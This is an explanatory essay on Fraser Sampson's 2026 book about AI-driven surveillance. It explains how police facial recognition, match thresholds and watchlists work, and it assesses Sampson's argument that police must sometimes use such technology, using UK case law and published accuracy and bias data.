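# Fraser Sampson's 2026 book on AI surveillance and the case for deploying it accountably

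## The book, its author and how police facial recognition works

*How AI-Driven Surveillance is Changing our World* (2026) is a collection of short essays by Fraser Sampson, a lawyer and former police officer who served as the United Kingdom's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner from 2021 to 2023. The essays are about AI-driven surveillance, which means watching people with devices whose software can recognise, search for, track or draw conclusions about them as well as record them. Police facial recognition is the best-known example. The essays also cover household appliances, voice assistants and deepfakes, which are synthetic pictures or recordings that pass for real ones.

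Springer Nature published the book, subtitled *Do Robots Have the Right to Remain Silent?*, in July 2026 in its series Security Informatics and Law Enforcement. Booksellers' advance listings describe a 162-page hardback but give different publication dates, 14 July in one and 24 July in another. The book has an introduction, twenty essays and a conclusion, averaging about seven pages each. In *Remember Privacy?*, a post on Springer Nature's community site, Sampson explains that each chapter stands alone and that the style is non-technical and conversational. He addresses the post to policymakers, engineers, academics and "concerned citizens", and describes the essays as a response to questions people had asked him about surveillance.

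According to the publisher, the book expands on Sampson's regular column in Biometric Update, a trade news site for the identification industry. Many of the essays have forerunners there, and several titles are almost unchanged. Sampson had already written columns on whether convenience or security came first and on "emerging technology or emergency surveillance". The title essay shares its question with a December 2024 column, *Do robots have the right to remain silent?*, which begins with the police caution in England and its American counterpart, the Miranda warning. The columns give Sampson's views at the time, and the chapters may add to them or depart from them.

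The chapters of Sampson's book fall into a few rough groups. After an opening survey of how surveillance capability has changed, some early chapters are about devices and fraud, covering whether AI-driven devices are just another step in evolution, why China would want to hack a fridge, and how to avoid identity scams. A larger group is about cameras and the police, with essays on why CCTV "has no future", whether the police ever forget a face, why rankings of the world's most surveilled cities mislead, where forces should point their AI, and what has been stopping them from using facial recognition. Another group is about privacy, covering the trade-off between convenience and security, emergency powers, the saying that people who have done nothing wrong have nothing to worry about, and the right to go missing. The title essay and "Does the camera ever lie" are about evidence: whether the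 police may use what a person has told a smart device, and how courts will cope with faked images. "Who watches the watchdogs' AI" is about oversight, and "What can we see in the Molka Mirror" takes its name from the Korean word for covert filming. The last essay, "Welcome to Shrinkworld", is about how far the state may shrink everyone's world to catch a suspect. The publisher frames all the essays with three tests: what is technologically possible, legally permissible and societally acceptable.

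No independent review of the book had been found by early December 2026. The available descriptions of its contents come from the publisher and Sampson, who both have an interest in its reception.

### Sampson's career

Sampson has spent most of his career in or around the police. He served as an officer, then qualified as a solicitor. According to *Fraser Sampson*, in the business directory The Org, his posts from 2008 to 2019 included chief executive and solicitor of the West Yorkshire Police Authority and of the police and crime commissioner's office that replaced it, both of which were responsible for holding the force to account. He became Commissioner in March 2021, the first person to hold the joint post, and left on 31 October 2023 while the government was planning to abolish it. He is now Professor of Governance and National Security at Sheffield Hallam University, in a research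 centre on terrorism and organised crime, and advises the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security on biometrics.

The Commissioner holds an independent office that combines two posts created by the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. The Commissioner reviews how the police keep and use DNA profiles and fingerprints. These are forms of biometrics, which are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as a face, fingerprint or gait, used to identify a person. The Commissioner also encourages compliance with the Surveillance Camera Code and reviews how well it works. This statutory code of practice covers cameras that police and local authorities run openly in public places in England and Wales.

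Sampson became a non-executive director of Facewatch, which supplies live facial recognition to shops, the day after he left office, according to Biometric Update's *Former UK Biometrics Commissioner joins Facewatch in advisory role*. Facewatch presented the appointment as a sign of its commitment to high ethical and legal standards. Companies House's entry for the company, *FACEWATCH LIMITED*, dates the directorship from 1 November 2023 and shows no resignation in filings up to 23 December 2025. Biometric Update's author page, *Articles By Fraser Sampson*, describes the post in the present tense. On that evidence, he was still a director about seven months before the book came out. The publisher's biography of him does not mention the directorship.

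### From camera to alert

Much of the dispute about Sampson's case depends on details of the technology. Live facial recognition (LFR) compares, in real time, the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, a set of face images prepared beforehand. Officers choose whom to include, typically people wanted by the police or the courts, people under court-ordered restrictions, and sometimes missing people. Most of the images are custody photographs, which the police take after an arrest. Some London deployments have used watchlists of more than ten thousand faces.

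The camera may be mounted on a police van for an afternoon or on a lamp post for months. Aljishi (2026), in *The police are scanning your face. Nobody voted for that*, a student essay on the University of Glasgow's website, describes two cameras in Croydon, in south London, that scan each passer-by in less than a second. The system checks each face against a watchlist, which is a selection from the pictures that the police hold, although Aljishi describes this as a check against a police database. The difference matters because a force can keep a deployment narrow mainly by limiting the names on the watchlist.

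The software starts with detection, searching each frame of video for anything shaped like a face. It marks the area and straightens the image so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. It does not yet have any information about whose face it is. Faces that are too small, too blurred or turned too far away go no further, so they cannot trigger an alert.

A neural network then converts the straightened image into a template, a list of numbers that is often several hundred entries long. Older systems used a table of distances between the eyes and the nose, but nobody decides in advance what each number in a template stands for. Engineers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists, despite changes in lighting, expression or age, and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The system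 has already put every image on the watchlist through the same process.

The software then compares the passer-by's template with each template on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score for each pair. One common method treats each template as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and close to 0 if the templates have nothing in common. Manufacturers scale their scores differently, so a score from one product means little on another. The score is not a probability, so 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person.

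The match threshold is the similarity score above which the system reports a possible match. When a pair of images reaches it, the system alerts nearby officers, usually on a phone or tablet, and shows them the street image beside the watchlist image and why the person is on the watchlist. If no pair reaches the threshold, neither the officers nor the passer-by would notice anything.

The officer then compares the two pictures with the person, and may decide the match is wrong and do nothing. Otherwise, the officer can approach the person, ask questions and check records. Even a correct match may not lead to an arrest, because the person may be complying with the conditions that put them on the list, or the warrant may be out of date.

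In British police practice, the system immediately and automatically deletes the template of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert. Officers delete the watchlist after the deployment, normally within a day. Forces may keep the ordinary video from the same camera for longer, as they would other CCTV footage, and an alert that leads to an arrest leaves a record in the case file.

### What the threshold trades away

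Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A false alert matches a passer-by to a different person on the watchlist. A missed match occurs when someone on the watchlist walks past but scores below the threshold. With the same software, cameras and watchlist, raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases missed matches, and lowering it does the reverse.

The length of the watchlist matters as well, because the system compares every passer-by with each face on it. Let *f* be the chance that a single comparison between two different people wrongly passes the threshold, and *N* the number of faces on the list. If the comparisons were independent, a passer-by who is not on the list would have a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* chance of setting off at least one false alert, which is very close to *N* × *f* when *f* is tiny. Real comparisons are not fully independent, since some faces resemble many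 others, but the formula gives the right sense of scale.

In an invented example, 50,000 people walk past a camera in a day, 20 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000, and *f* is one in 50 million. Each passer-by has about a one in 5,000 chance of setting off a false alert, so there are about ten false alerts. If the system also correctly identifies 18 of the 20 people on the list, officers receive about 28 alerts, and more than a third are wrong. If the force then raises the threshold so that *f* falls to a tenth of its former value and the system finds only 14 of the 20, about one alert in 15 is false, but the system misses six people on the list instead of two.

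The same day yields two very different error rates. At the lower threshold, the system wrongly flags one passer-by in 5,000, which is the risk to a random member of the public. More than a third of its alerts are also wrong, which indicates how much an officer should trust an alert. Both figures are accurate, so a police force and its critics can each quote the one that suits them. The second rate rises when fewer people on the list are in the crowd, even if the software performs as before.

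Better software and sharper images reduce both false alerts and missed matches. A shorter watchlist cuts false alerts roughly in proportion, but police are then no longer looking for the people removed from it. Once the software, images and watchlist are settled, a force that sets the threshold is choosing how many people its officers may wrongly stop for each person they find, which is as much a policing decision as an engineering one.

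### Searches after the event, identity checks and ordinary CCTV

Retrospective facial recognition means searching a database for a stored image of an unknown person after the event. A detective might have a still from a shop camera, a doorbell or a witness's phone. The software makes a template in the same way, but then compares it with a large store of known faces, such as the custody photographs on a national police database. It commonly returns a ranked list of candidates for a trained examiner to review. The police are not scanning a crowd and do not have to decide within seconds, but the search carries a different risk. A system set to return the closest faces will return them even if the person in the picture is not in the database, in which case every candidate is wrong. The police should therefore treat a result as a lead to test against other evidence.

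The two uses also affect different people. Live recognition processes everyone who walks down a street during a deployment, almost none of whom are on the list. Retrospective recognition instead makes everyone in the database a possible match in every search, including people whom the police arrested but never charged, if their pictures are still there. A handheld version falls between the two. An officer photographs a person during an encounter and searches for the face on the spot.

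A passport gate or a phone's face unlock makes a simpler, one-to-one comparison between the face in front of it and the one face that should be there. The person usually cooperates, looks straight at the camera in reasonable light and claims to be a particular person. Making one comparison instead of ten thousand also leaves far fewer chances of a false match. Good results at an airport gate are therefore weak evidence of how often a system will be wrong in a shopping street.

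Ordinary CCTV does not compare faces. In Biometric Update's *Transplanting biometrics in police CCTV may create Frankenstein effect*, Sampson describes cameras above head height that record whatever happens below and relay it to a control room, where people watch banks of screens. Such a camera can help to identify someone only if a person recognises the face, at the time or afterwards. In *Remember Privacy?*, Sampson argues that all the research on whether public cameras affect crime took place "before the camera knew it was looking for people". If so, the older findings cannot show whether the new systems work.

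The two kinds of camera are also becoming harder to tell apart. Sampson wrote the column because a London borough had announced that it would build police LFR into its street surveillance system, and he urged a pause before combining the two. The deployment of an LFR van is visible and has a beginning and an end. Once LFR is built into the street cameras, a passer-by cannot tell from the equipment whether it is only recording the street or also searching it for a face.

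## The book's argument: three tests and a duty to use what works

The London borough that planned to build LFR into its street cameras had to find out whether the equipment could do the job, whether the law allowed it, and whether residents would accept it. Sampson considers all three questions before taking a position. His publisher defines technological possibility as "what can be done", legal permissibility as "what must/must not be done", and societal acceptability as what citizens support or expect. Sampson (2025) gives nearly the same definitions in an academic chapter, *Policing, AI and the New Surveillance Relationship*, and explains that he found these perspectives helpful as Commissioner. He calls the set a triptych.

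The legal and societal tests are broader than their names suggest. "Legally permissible" covers what the police must do as well as what they must not do. "Societally acceptable" covers what people will support and what they expect. Either test can therefore count for or against using a technology, and Sampson relies on this to argue that the police must sometimes use AI.

Sampson says the police tend to focus on their legal powers, companies on what the product does, and most of the public on their phones. His example of what goes wrong is early predictive policing, in which forces used software to estimate where crimes would happen next. Some forces tried to predict street robbery with algorithms designed to predict earthquake aftershocks. He does not name a force or a product.

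The borrowing had some logic. An earthquake raises the chance of another one nearby for a while, and an aftershock model estimates how quickly that extra risk fades with time and distance. Some crimes also cluster, so a program can treat each recorded crime like an earthquake. The expected rate of crime at place *x* and time *t* is usually modeled as *μ*(*x*) + Σ *g*(*t* − *tᵢ*, *x* − *xᵢ*), where *μ* is the normal rate at that place and *g* is the extra risk from each earlier crime *i*. The program then highlights the places with the highest expected rates for officers to patrol.

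In his 2024 column *Remote biometric surveillance and policing*, Sampson blames the order in which the forces acted. They adopted the technology, looked at the law without examining it in detail, and tried to persuade the public last. He finds it ironic that forces with an aftershock predictor did not foresee the aftershocks to public trust.

The example also points to a weakness in the first test. Seismometers record earthquakes wherever they happen, but the police mostly record crimes that victims report or officers find. If the program sends more officers to a street and they record more crime there, the next forecast will rate the street higher even if nothing else has changed. A force could confirm that the software runs without learning whether it predicts robbery. Sampson discusses accuracy and bias under the technological heading, but "what can be done" is loose wording. For policing,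 the test is useful only if "possible" means that someone has shown the product works for the job in question.

### Denmark Hill

Sampson's best example in favour of LFR is an arrest at Denmark Hill, in south London, in January 2025. A convicted sex offender, banned by court order from contact with children under 14, was on a police watchlist. In *Is this the perfect use case for police facial recognition?*, Sampson says the camera on a police van picked him out as he walked down the street with a six-year-old girl. He had befriended the girl and her mother, who did not know about his record or the order, and had collected the girl from school. He was carrying a knife. The judge concluded that he had a sexual motive and sentenced him to two years in prison.

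On the first test, the equipment was in place and matched the right man, but the match only told officers who he was. The order did not bar him from walking down a street, so the alert mattered because an officer could see that he had a child with him. One correct alert also doesn't show how often the system is wrong.

On the second test, Sampson stresses that the man was on the watchlist because of a court order, so this was not "general surveillance" of the public. That is true of the man himself, but the van also scanned everyone else who walked past. The court order is a good reason to look for him, and the police need a further reason to scan people it does not cover. Sampson accepts that they must show every deployment to be "necessary, justified and proportionate", even in a case as clear as this one. He does not say how long the watchlist was or how many people were scanned, which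 would both matter to that judgement.

The third test would require residents to accept deployments that find nobody or lead officers to stop the wrong person, as well as the one that found a man with a knife and a child. Hardly anyone would object to that result, but the police had to decide whether to send the van before they knew what it would find. Sampson makes a similar point when he writes that trust will take more than "a collective sigh of relief". He calls the case "near perfect" and expects others to be less clear.

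### From "can" to "must"

Sampson also suggests that the law may sometimes require the police to use LFR. Privacy regulators like to say that just because you can do something doesn't mean you must. Sampson thinks this is sound advice for companies and private individuals but doubts that it always holds for the police. His argument in the 2025 chapter runs roughly as follows:

1. The police in England and Wales have a legal duty to protect people from certain serious harms, using the means readily available to them.
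2. Proven AI-driven surveillance is one of those means, or soon will be.
3. The public expects the police to use technology to prevent or investigate certain offences.
4. Therefore, what the police can do is sometimes what they must do.

He has made versions of this claim for years, with varying confidence. In 2021, soon after he became Commissioner, he told the *Financial Times* that the police had no choice but to use facial recognition and any other technology that could help them fight crime, according to Biometric Update's *UK Commissioner defends face biometrics use by police as practical necessity*. By 2024 he was writing that the available means "arguably" include surveillance technology, and he phrased the "must" as a question. In *Just because they can*, a column from April 2026, he asks again whether the police must do something because they can, and answers, "In some circumstances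 it just might." By then he had become more confident about the technology itself. In the same column, he describes facial recognition as an effective, inexpensive tool that the police can use at scale, and argues that it has changed what counts as an effective investigation.

The column also makes a moral argument. Sampson imagines a child groomed online who is travelling by train to meet the abuser, and asks whether we would forgive the police or the train companies if they could have used LFR to find the child but didn't. He compares this with two American cases in which juries found technology companies negligent over harm from their products, although the companies are appealing. The comparison is limited because the companies made the products at issue, whereas police who leave a camera switched off have not created the danger. Sampson also notes that English and Welsh forces have no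 specific duty of care towards the public as a whole.

Throughout his columns, Sampson makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. In 2024 he wrote that accountability means answering for decisions not to use available technology as well as for decisions to use it. In *What we talk about when we talk about biometrics and policing*, he similarly wants the debate to include the risks of not using these tools. Intersec (2024), a security trade magazine, also raised the ethical implications of the police choosing to go without them. A force can meet this standard of accountability without deploying LFR, by recording why it decided against it.

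The premise about public expectation is the weakest of the three. Sampson's source for it in the chapter is the national policing digital strategy, which is the police's own document. A few pages later, he describes public attitudes to police facial recognition as ambivalent and says an assumption of support is hard to corroborate. A popular expectation would not create a legal duty either. English courts do protect what they call legitimate expectations, but these normally come from a public body's own promise or settled practice. The argument for a legal "must" therefore rests on the police's duty to protect people, for which Sampson relies on one case.

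### What the Supreme Court decided in DSD

The case is the UK Supreme Court's *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v DSD and another* (2018), or *DSD*. The commissioner in the title is the head of London's Metropolitan Police, a role unrelated to Sampson's former office. Between 2003 and 2008 John Worboys, a London taxi driver, committed sexual offences against many women. Two of them, known in court as DSD and NBV, reported their assaults to the police. Worboys attacked DSD in 2003, but the police did not identify him as her attacker at the time. They arrested him soon after he attacked NBV in 2007 but released him without charge. They connected the two women's cases to him only after a review of sexual assaults in February 2008 and a media appeal. A court eventually convicted him on 19 counts, according to the Supreme Court's press summary.

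DSD and NBV sued the police under the Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people bring claims against public authorities for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights. They relied on Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. Since a private individual had committed the assaults, the courts had to decide whether Article 3 obliges the police to investigate such crimes properly, and whether victims can claim compensation if the police fail to do so. The High Court and the Court of Appeal found for the women, and all five Supreme Court judges dismissed the police's appeal. Etienne (2018), in *Case Comment*, called the outcome "a resounding defeat" for the force.

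Lord Kerr, who wrote the main judgment, defined the duty using earlier decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. After a credible allegation of serious harm, the police must act promptly and take "all reasonable steps available to them to secure the evidence". The obligation is "one of means, not of result", so police who investigate properly but never catch the offender have not breached it.

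The failings in the Worboys investigation were basic. Reception staff did not record names, addresses and vehicle registrations. Officers were slow to interview a witness who could have identified Worboys, failed to carry out searches and did not connect the many complaints against him. One failing did involve a camera. Worboys had driven his taxi to a police station, and the police knew when he arrived and left. If they had checked the CCTV footage, they could have read the taxi's registration number and traced him.

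The judges disagreed about how closely courts should examine police work. Lord Hughes thought the duty was to have proper laws and policing structures and to run them in good faith. He worried that courts would otherwise scrutinise police choices about lines of inquiry and the use of limited resources. Lord Kerr, Lady Hale and Lord Neuberger held that serious mistakes in a single investigation were enough. According to the legal reference site Crimeline's summary, *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v DSD and another*, Lord Mance had doubts about the European court's reasoning but thought its case law too settled to ignore. But Lord Kerr wrote that only "obvious and significant shortcomings" could lead to a claim, and he did not expect every complaint of burglary, car theft or fraud to lead to one.

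Sampson overstates how much the case was about prevention. In the April 2026 column, he writes that the court found the police liable for failing to protect citizens from an offender they were investigating, partly because of the "means" by which they might have prevented harm to later victims. But the duty in the case was to investigate. Worboys had attacked DSD before the investigation began, so a better investigation could not have protected her, yet she still won her claim. Lord Kerr agreed with the Court of Appeal that the main concern was the quality of the state's investigative steps, not their effect on the claimant.

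Sampson also reads the word "means" more broadly than the judges did. In "means, not result", it refers to making a proper effort, not to equipment. The judgment still gives his reading some support, because the police must take the reasonable steps open to them, and those steps may involve technology, as the CCTV failing shows. Lord Kerr also thought that proper investigations help to deter crime, and the trial judge found that without the mistakes officers would have taken steps capable of leading to Worboys's arrest. A court could extend that reasoning to a face search, but only when police are investigating a reported crime.

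### From an investigation to a crowd

DSD fits retrospective facial recognition best. Suppose a woman reports a rape, a shop camera has a clear picture of the attacker, and the force has a lawful search system that nobody uses. Failing to run the search is much like leaving the footage unchecked at the police station. One missed search might still count as an isolated error, and a court would look at the rest of the investigation, but the police would have to explain why they didn't search.

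A live search for a known suspect is the next closest. Sampson's example is the attack on the New York subway in April 2022, when a man set off a smoke bomb on a crowded train and shot ten people. The police soon knew who he was and had good pictures of him, but they took about 36 hours to catch him. They did not use LFR. If they had been able to search the subway's cameras for his face, Sampson asks, on what basis could they responsibly have refused? The European Convention does not apply in New York, but under it police in London would have had a duty to investigate a similar attack. Their watchlist would also have contained only one person, which keeps false alerts down.

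The condition "had they been able to" matters because Lord Kerr's test covers reasonable steps that are available to the police. He did not suggest that a force must buy a system in case it is useful one day. According to Crimeline, Lord Neuberger thought limiting claims to serious defects would protect the police from an impossible or disproportionate burden. The case therefore supports a duty to use an existing system much more readily than a duty to install cameras across a city.

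Routine deployments, in which a van scans a shopping street for anyone on a list of thousands, are further away still. At Denmark Hill there was no reported crime against the girl for the police to investigate. Human rights law has a separate duty to prevent harm, called the Osman duty after a 1998 European case, but it applies when there is a real and immediate threat. Lords Hughes and Mance both distinguished it from the duty to investigate. The police knew that the man was a risk to children in general, but nothing in Sampson's account suggests that they knew about this girl. If they had not deployed the van that day, it is hard to see which duty they would have broken. Sampson writes that we won't know whether the facts would have met the legal threshold.

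His imagined child on the train is a better case for "must" than the real arrest. The police would know who was in danger, roughly where the child was, and that the meeting was about to happen. If the station cameras already had approved LFR, a decision not to switch it on would need a very good reason. But officers at the station or the location of the child's phone might be enough without it, so the duty would still be to take reasonable steps, which might include LFR.

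The "must" also depends on the police having a lawful way to use the system, because an unlawful step is not a reasonable one. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use of LFR had not been in accordance with the law. Sampson's own chapter correctly describes that challenge as successful, but in his April 2026 column he mistakenly writes that the court found police use of facial recognition did not breach the duty to act "in accordance with law". He also wonders in the column when a court will hear the opposite question, whether police were wrong not to use it. After Denmark Hill, he wrote that he knew of nobody who had yet relied on the human rights argument for using LFR.

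### When the tests conflict

Sampson does not rank the three tests, and he warns against overemphasising one at the expense of the others. He usually calls them perspectives or vantage points, and in the chapter he uses them to see how much weight a policy gives to each, not to pass or fail it. In the 2024 column he writes that societal expectation will "ultimately determine democratic accountability". This might suggest the public makes the final decision, but he does not say what should happen if the public wants something the law forbids.

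Some conflicts have an obvious answer. If the law requires something that a police computer system can't do, the police need to fix the system. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the police policy on keeping custody photographs was unlawful, and told the police to revise it in months, not years. Years later, they still held large numbers of images of people with no convictions, and argued that their database could not delete them in bulk. Sampson rejects this defence as unacceptable to the public and legally unsound.

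The right decision is less obvious when a deployment is lawful but local people oppose it. The chief constable could go ahead, hold a consultation or drop the idea, and in each case would have considered all three perspectives. Legal duties can also conflict. Article 3 of the Convention may oblige the police to look for a dangerous man, while Article 8, the right to respect for private life, protects the people whose faces they would scan to find him. Both fall under "legally permissible", so that test alone does not settle whether to deploy.

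Courts deal with this kind of conflict through the test of proportionality. When a public authority interferes with a right such as privacy, they ask four questions:

- **Legitimate aim:** is the purpose important enough to justify limiting the right?
- **Suitability:** does the measure actually help to achieve that purpose?
- **Necessity:** could the authority achieve it with something less intrusive?
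- **Fair balance:** do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

The authority has to satisfy the court on every question, so the court can reject a popular and effective measure because a milder one would have worked.

At Denmark Hill, protecting children from a known offender is plainly a legitimate aim. On suitability, the van did find him, but a court would want evidence about such deployments in general, not only the one that made the news. Necessity is harder to show, because closer supervision of the man or a warning to the girl's mother might have protected the girl without scanning the street. A court would need to know whether the police had tried these and why they were not enough. To judge the balance, it would weigh how serious the danger was against how many people the van scanned, how often it was wrong and what happened to the data.

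None of Sampson's three definitions includes a search for a less intrusive alternative. They also give public opinion a bigger role than a court would. Rights exist partly to protect people whom the majority would be happy to see watched, so strong support for live facial recognition does not make it proportionate. But a lawful deployment can still damage relations between the police and a neighbourhood, and a court might never hear about that damage. The three tests are also useful to a council considering buying a system, or a company designing a doorbell, long before a case reaches a judge. They work well as a checklist, but the police need to assess proportionality to reach a decision.

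Sampson also needs it to limit his argument that the police "must" use AI. He concedes that blanket use of AI biometrics "would probably stop something happening somewhere". If the police had to use every available tool that might prevent serious harm, they would have to scan everyone all the time, which he does not support. He concludes that they "sometimes" must use AI. That is reasonable only if something determines when, and his requirement that each deployment be necessary and proportionate largely determines this.

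### Whether the book says "can and must"

According to one summary of Sampson's book, the police can and must deploy AI surveillance accountably. The phrase "can and must" does not appear in the publisher's description or in Sampson's own account of the book, and no published source for it had been found by early December 2026. It could mean that the police must use AI surveillance, or only that they must be accountable if they do.

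The closest match is in the 2025 chapter. The "must" resembles the argument about duty, and the "can" resembles a passage in the conclusion, where Sampson credits British police with adopting breathalysers, DNA profiling and Tasers while "deploying it accountably and proportionately". These precedents are encouraging but not very close to LFR, because officers use a breathalyser or a Taser on one person at a time, whereas an LFR camera scans everyone who walks past. Sampson does not claim that the technologies are the same. He criticises the police for presenting facial recognition as a simple extension of photography, and writes that they did not win acceptance for the earlier tools by claiming that those were nothing new.

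Sampson describes the book more tentatively than the summary does. In *Remember Privacy?*, he calls it "a guidebook" to the technological, legal and societal implications of surveillance technology. Most of the essay titles are questions, and the last essay ends with an open question. But he isn't neutral. He thinks the useful question about facial recognition is what has held the police back until now, not whether they should be allowed to use it. That assumes they should be allowed to, which many of his critics dispute.

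Sampson can therefore fairly be said to think that the police can use AI surveillance legitimately if they are accountable for it. The stronger claim, that they must use it, comes from his chapter and columns, where he limits it to some circumstances and usually qualifies it with "may" or "might". He is firmer about what the police owe the public in return. In *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, a column published about two months after the book, Sampson (2026) argues that the more the police can do with biometrics, the more they will need to assure people about what they are not doing.

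## How well the technology works and whom it fails

Sampson's argument about what the police must do applies only to technology that works, and by April 2026 he was confident that facial recognition did. The police have published many figures that seem to support him, but most cover arrests and false alerts, which are the easiest results to record. There is much less evidence about missed matches or the effect on crime.

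### What the forces report

Wilding (2026) reports in *The rise of facial recognition policing* that British police scanned 8.6 million faces with live facial recognition in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before. Wilding works for Liberty Investigates, a newsroom owned by the civil liberties group Liberty, which took part in the 2020 court case against South Wales Police.

London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to these scans, over a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports ten false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at least 99 per cent of the alerts that officers resolved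 were correct. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* (2026) gives a running total of more than 2,100 arrests, and 12 false alerts for the previous year.

Other forces have had very different results. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces, received 61 alerts, all correct, and described the technology as "100 percent" accurate. That is a good record, but a system that averaged one false alert per 60,000 faces would still scan 180,000 without a false alert about one time in 20. The "100 percent" figure also leaves out anyone on the watchlist whom the cameras missed.

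The British Transport Police tried LFR at some of London's busiest stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the force had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was wrong. Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but the later official results were not much better. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the force eventually scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the system.

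In Croydon, over 470,000 people passed the Met's fixed cameras in six months and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The crowds in Croydon and at the stations were about the same size. The number of faces scanned, which forces often quote first, is therefore a poor predictor of what a deployment will achieve. Results depend much more on who is on the watchlist and whether they are likely to walk past the cameras.

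### How often an alert is right

The best published rates for a worked example come from *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. Corsight is one of the companies that supply live facial recognition to the police. At a match threshold of 55, which some forces have used, its system recognised 89 per cent of the people on the watchlist who walked past. With a watchlist of 18,000 images, NPL expects about one false alert for every 5,700 people who are not on it.

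Suppose 100,000 people pass the camera and 50 of them are on the list. On average, the camera will produce 44.5 correct alerts and 17.5 false ones, so about 72 per cent of alerts will be right. If only five listed people pass, it will produce about 4.5 correct alerts but still 17.5 false ones, so 20 per cent will be right.

A list of 1,800 images would cut the false alerts to fewer than two. If five people on it turned up, about 72 per cent of alerts would again be right. A force therefore gains little by adding thousands of names if the extra people are unlikely to be in the area. The station trial is the extreme case. By June the cameras had found no one on the list, and the only alert was wrong, even though the false alert rate was about one in 330,000.

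At NPL's rate of one in 5,700, three million faces would produce more than 500 false alerts, but the Met reported ten. One possible reason is that the Met uses software from another company, NEC. It may also use a stricter threshold or shorter lists. When NPL raised Corsight's threshold from 55 to 60, the expected false alerts fell to about one in 20,000, while the share of listed people recognised fell only from 89 to 87 per cent. The Met's count may also miss some false alerts, because officers have to find out who someone is before they know that an alert was false, and they may lose the person in the crowd.

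### The ten people wrongly flagged

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force said the sample was very small and any imbalance was "not statistically significant". Statisticians usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time.

A simple calculation casts doubt on the Met's conclusion. If 30 per cent of the people who passed the cameras were Black and false alerts fell on passers-by at random, the chance of at least eight in ten falling on Black people would be about 0.2 per cent. If half the passers-by were Black, it would be 5.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that the alerts were independent, which would be wrong if one person triggered several, and the Met may have made a different comparison. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of the gap, but chance is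 an unlikely explanation for it unless the crowds were about half Black.

The make-up of the watchlist may partly explain why facial recognition falsely matches Black people more often. False matches mostly pair people of the same ethnicity and sex, so a list with many Black faces gives each Black passer-by more chances of a false match. This could happen even if the software were equally accurate for every group. Being stopped by mistake is just as harmful if this is the cause, but a police force can check the explanation by publishing the make-up of its lists.

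### What an arrest count leaves out

Officers would have caught some of the 962 people anyway, at home or in a traffic stop. The officers beside the van could also have spent the day looking for them in other ways. A fair test would compare similar teams with similar lists of wanted people, some using cameras and some not, on arrests per hour and the seriousness of the offences.

The Met has offered a rough version of this comparison. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), told the High Court that each arrest by traditional methods cost 53.9 per cent more than one using facial recognition. The figure was based on officer hours, and the Met confirmed to Wilding that it left out both the offences involved and the cost of the technology. A force that spends £320,000 on a trial without an arrest has not saved money, even if its officers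 worked few hours.

The offences matter because forces tend to publicise the worst of them. Wilding combined police announcements with data from freedom of information requests and concluded that theft was the most common reason for an arrest. Big Brother Watch adds, in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*, that most people the Met's system flagged were not wanted for arrest. Watchlists also include people under court-ordered conditions, as at Denmark Hill, so those alerts were not necessarily mistakes or a waste of time. But a force should report how many of these checks uncovered a breach.

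### Testing live systems with volunteers

In ordinary use, nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walk past unnoticed. To measure this, researchers add volunteers to the list and send them past the cameras. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) did so for the Met and South Wales Police, using NEC's software. It recruited 401 people aged 12 to 76. Most came from acting and extras agencies, and the youngest were police cadets. They joined the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, and most walked past the cameras about ten times.

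The National Physical Laboratory found a substantial improvement in accuracy, and the Metropolitan Police cited the result as evidence that its system was free of bias. But at lower thresholds, 0.58 and 0.56, the system produced disproportionately more false matches for Black people, a statistically significant difference, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Pete Fussey, an academic who had independently reviewed the force's early trials, said there was too little data to support its claim that the system was free of bias.

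The 2026 Corsight test shows why Fussey's objection matters. NPL ran the 2022 videos through the newer software and compared the volunteers with about 180,000 custody photographs, evenly divided between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. At threshold 55, the software produced seven false alerts, involving three people, none of them white. NPL found no significant difference between ethnic groups and considered the system equitable at that setting, but with so few errors the test could easily have missed a real difference. At threshold 50, the software produced 21 false alerts and the difference became significant. The false alert rate was 1.71 per cent for Black volunteers, 0.20 per cent for Asian volunteers and zero for white volunteers.

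NPL's definition of "equitable" also allows significant differences in results if they have little practical effect. To judge that effect, NPL drew on police guidance that fewer than one passer-by in 1,000 should trigger a false alert. At threshold 50 with a list of 18,000, the expected rate for Black women was about one in 375, so the system failed. With a list of 1,800, the rate was about one in 3,750, so the system passed, although Black women were still much more likely than anyone else to trigger a false alert. This is a reasonable way to judge the risk from walking past a camera once, but it is less reassuring for people who do so every day.

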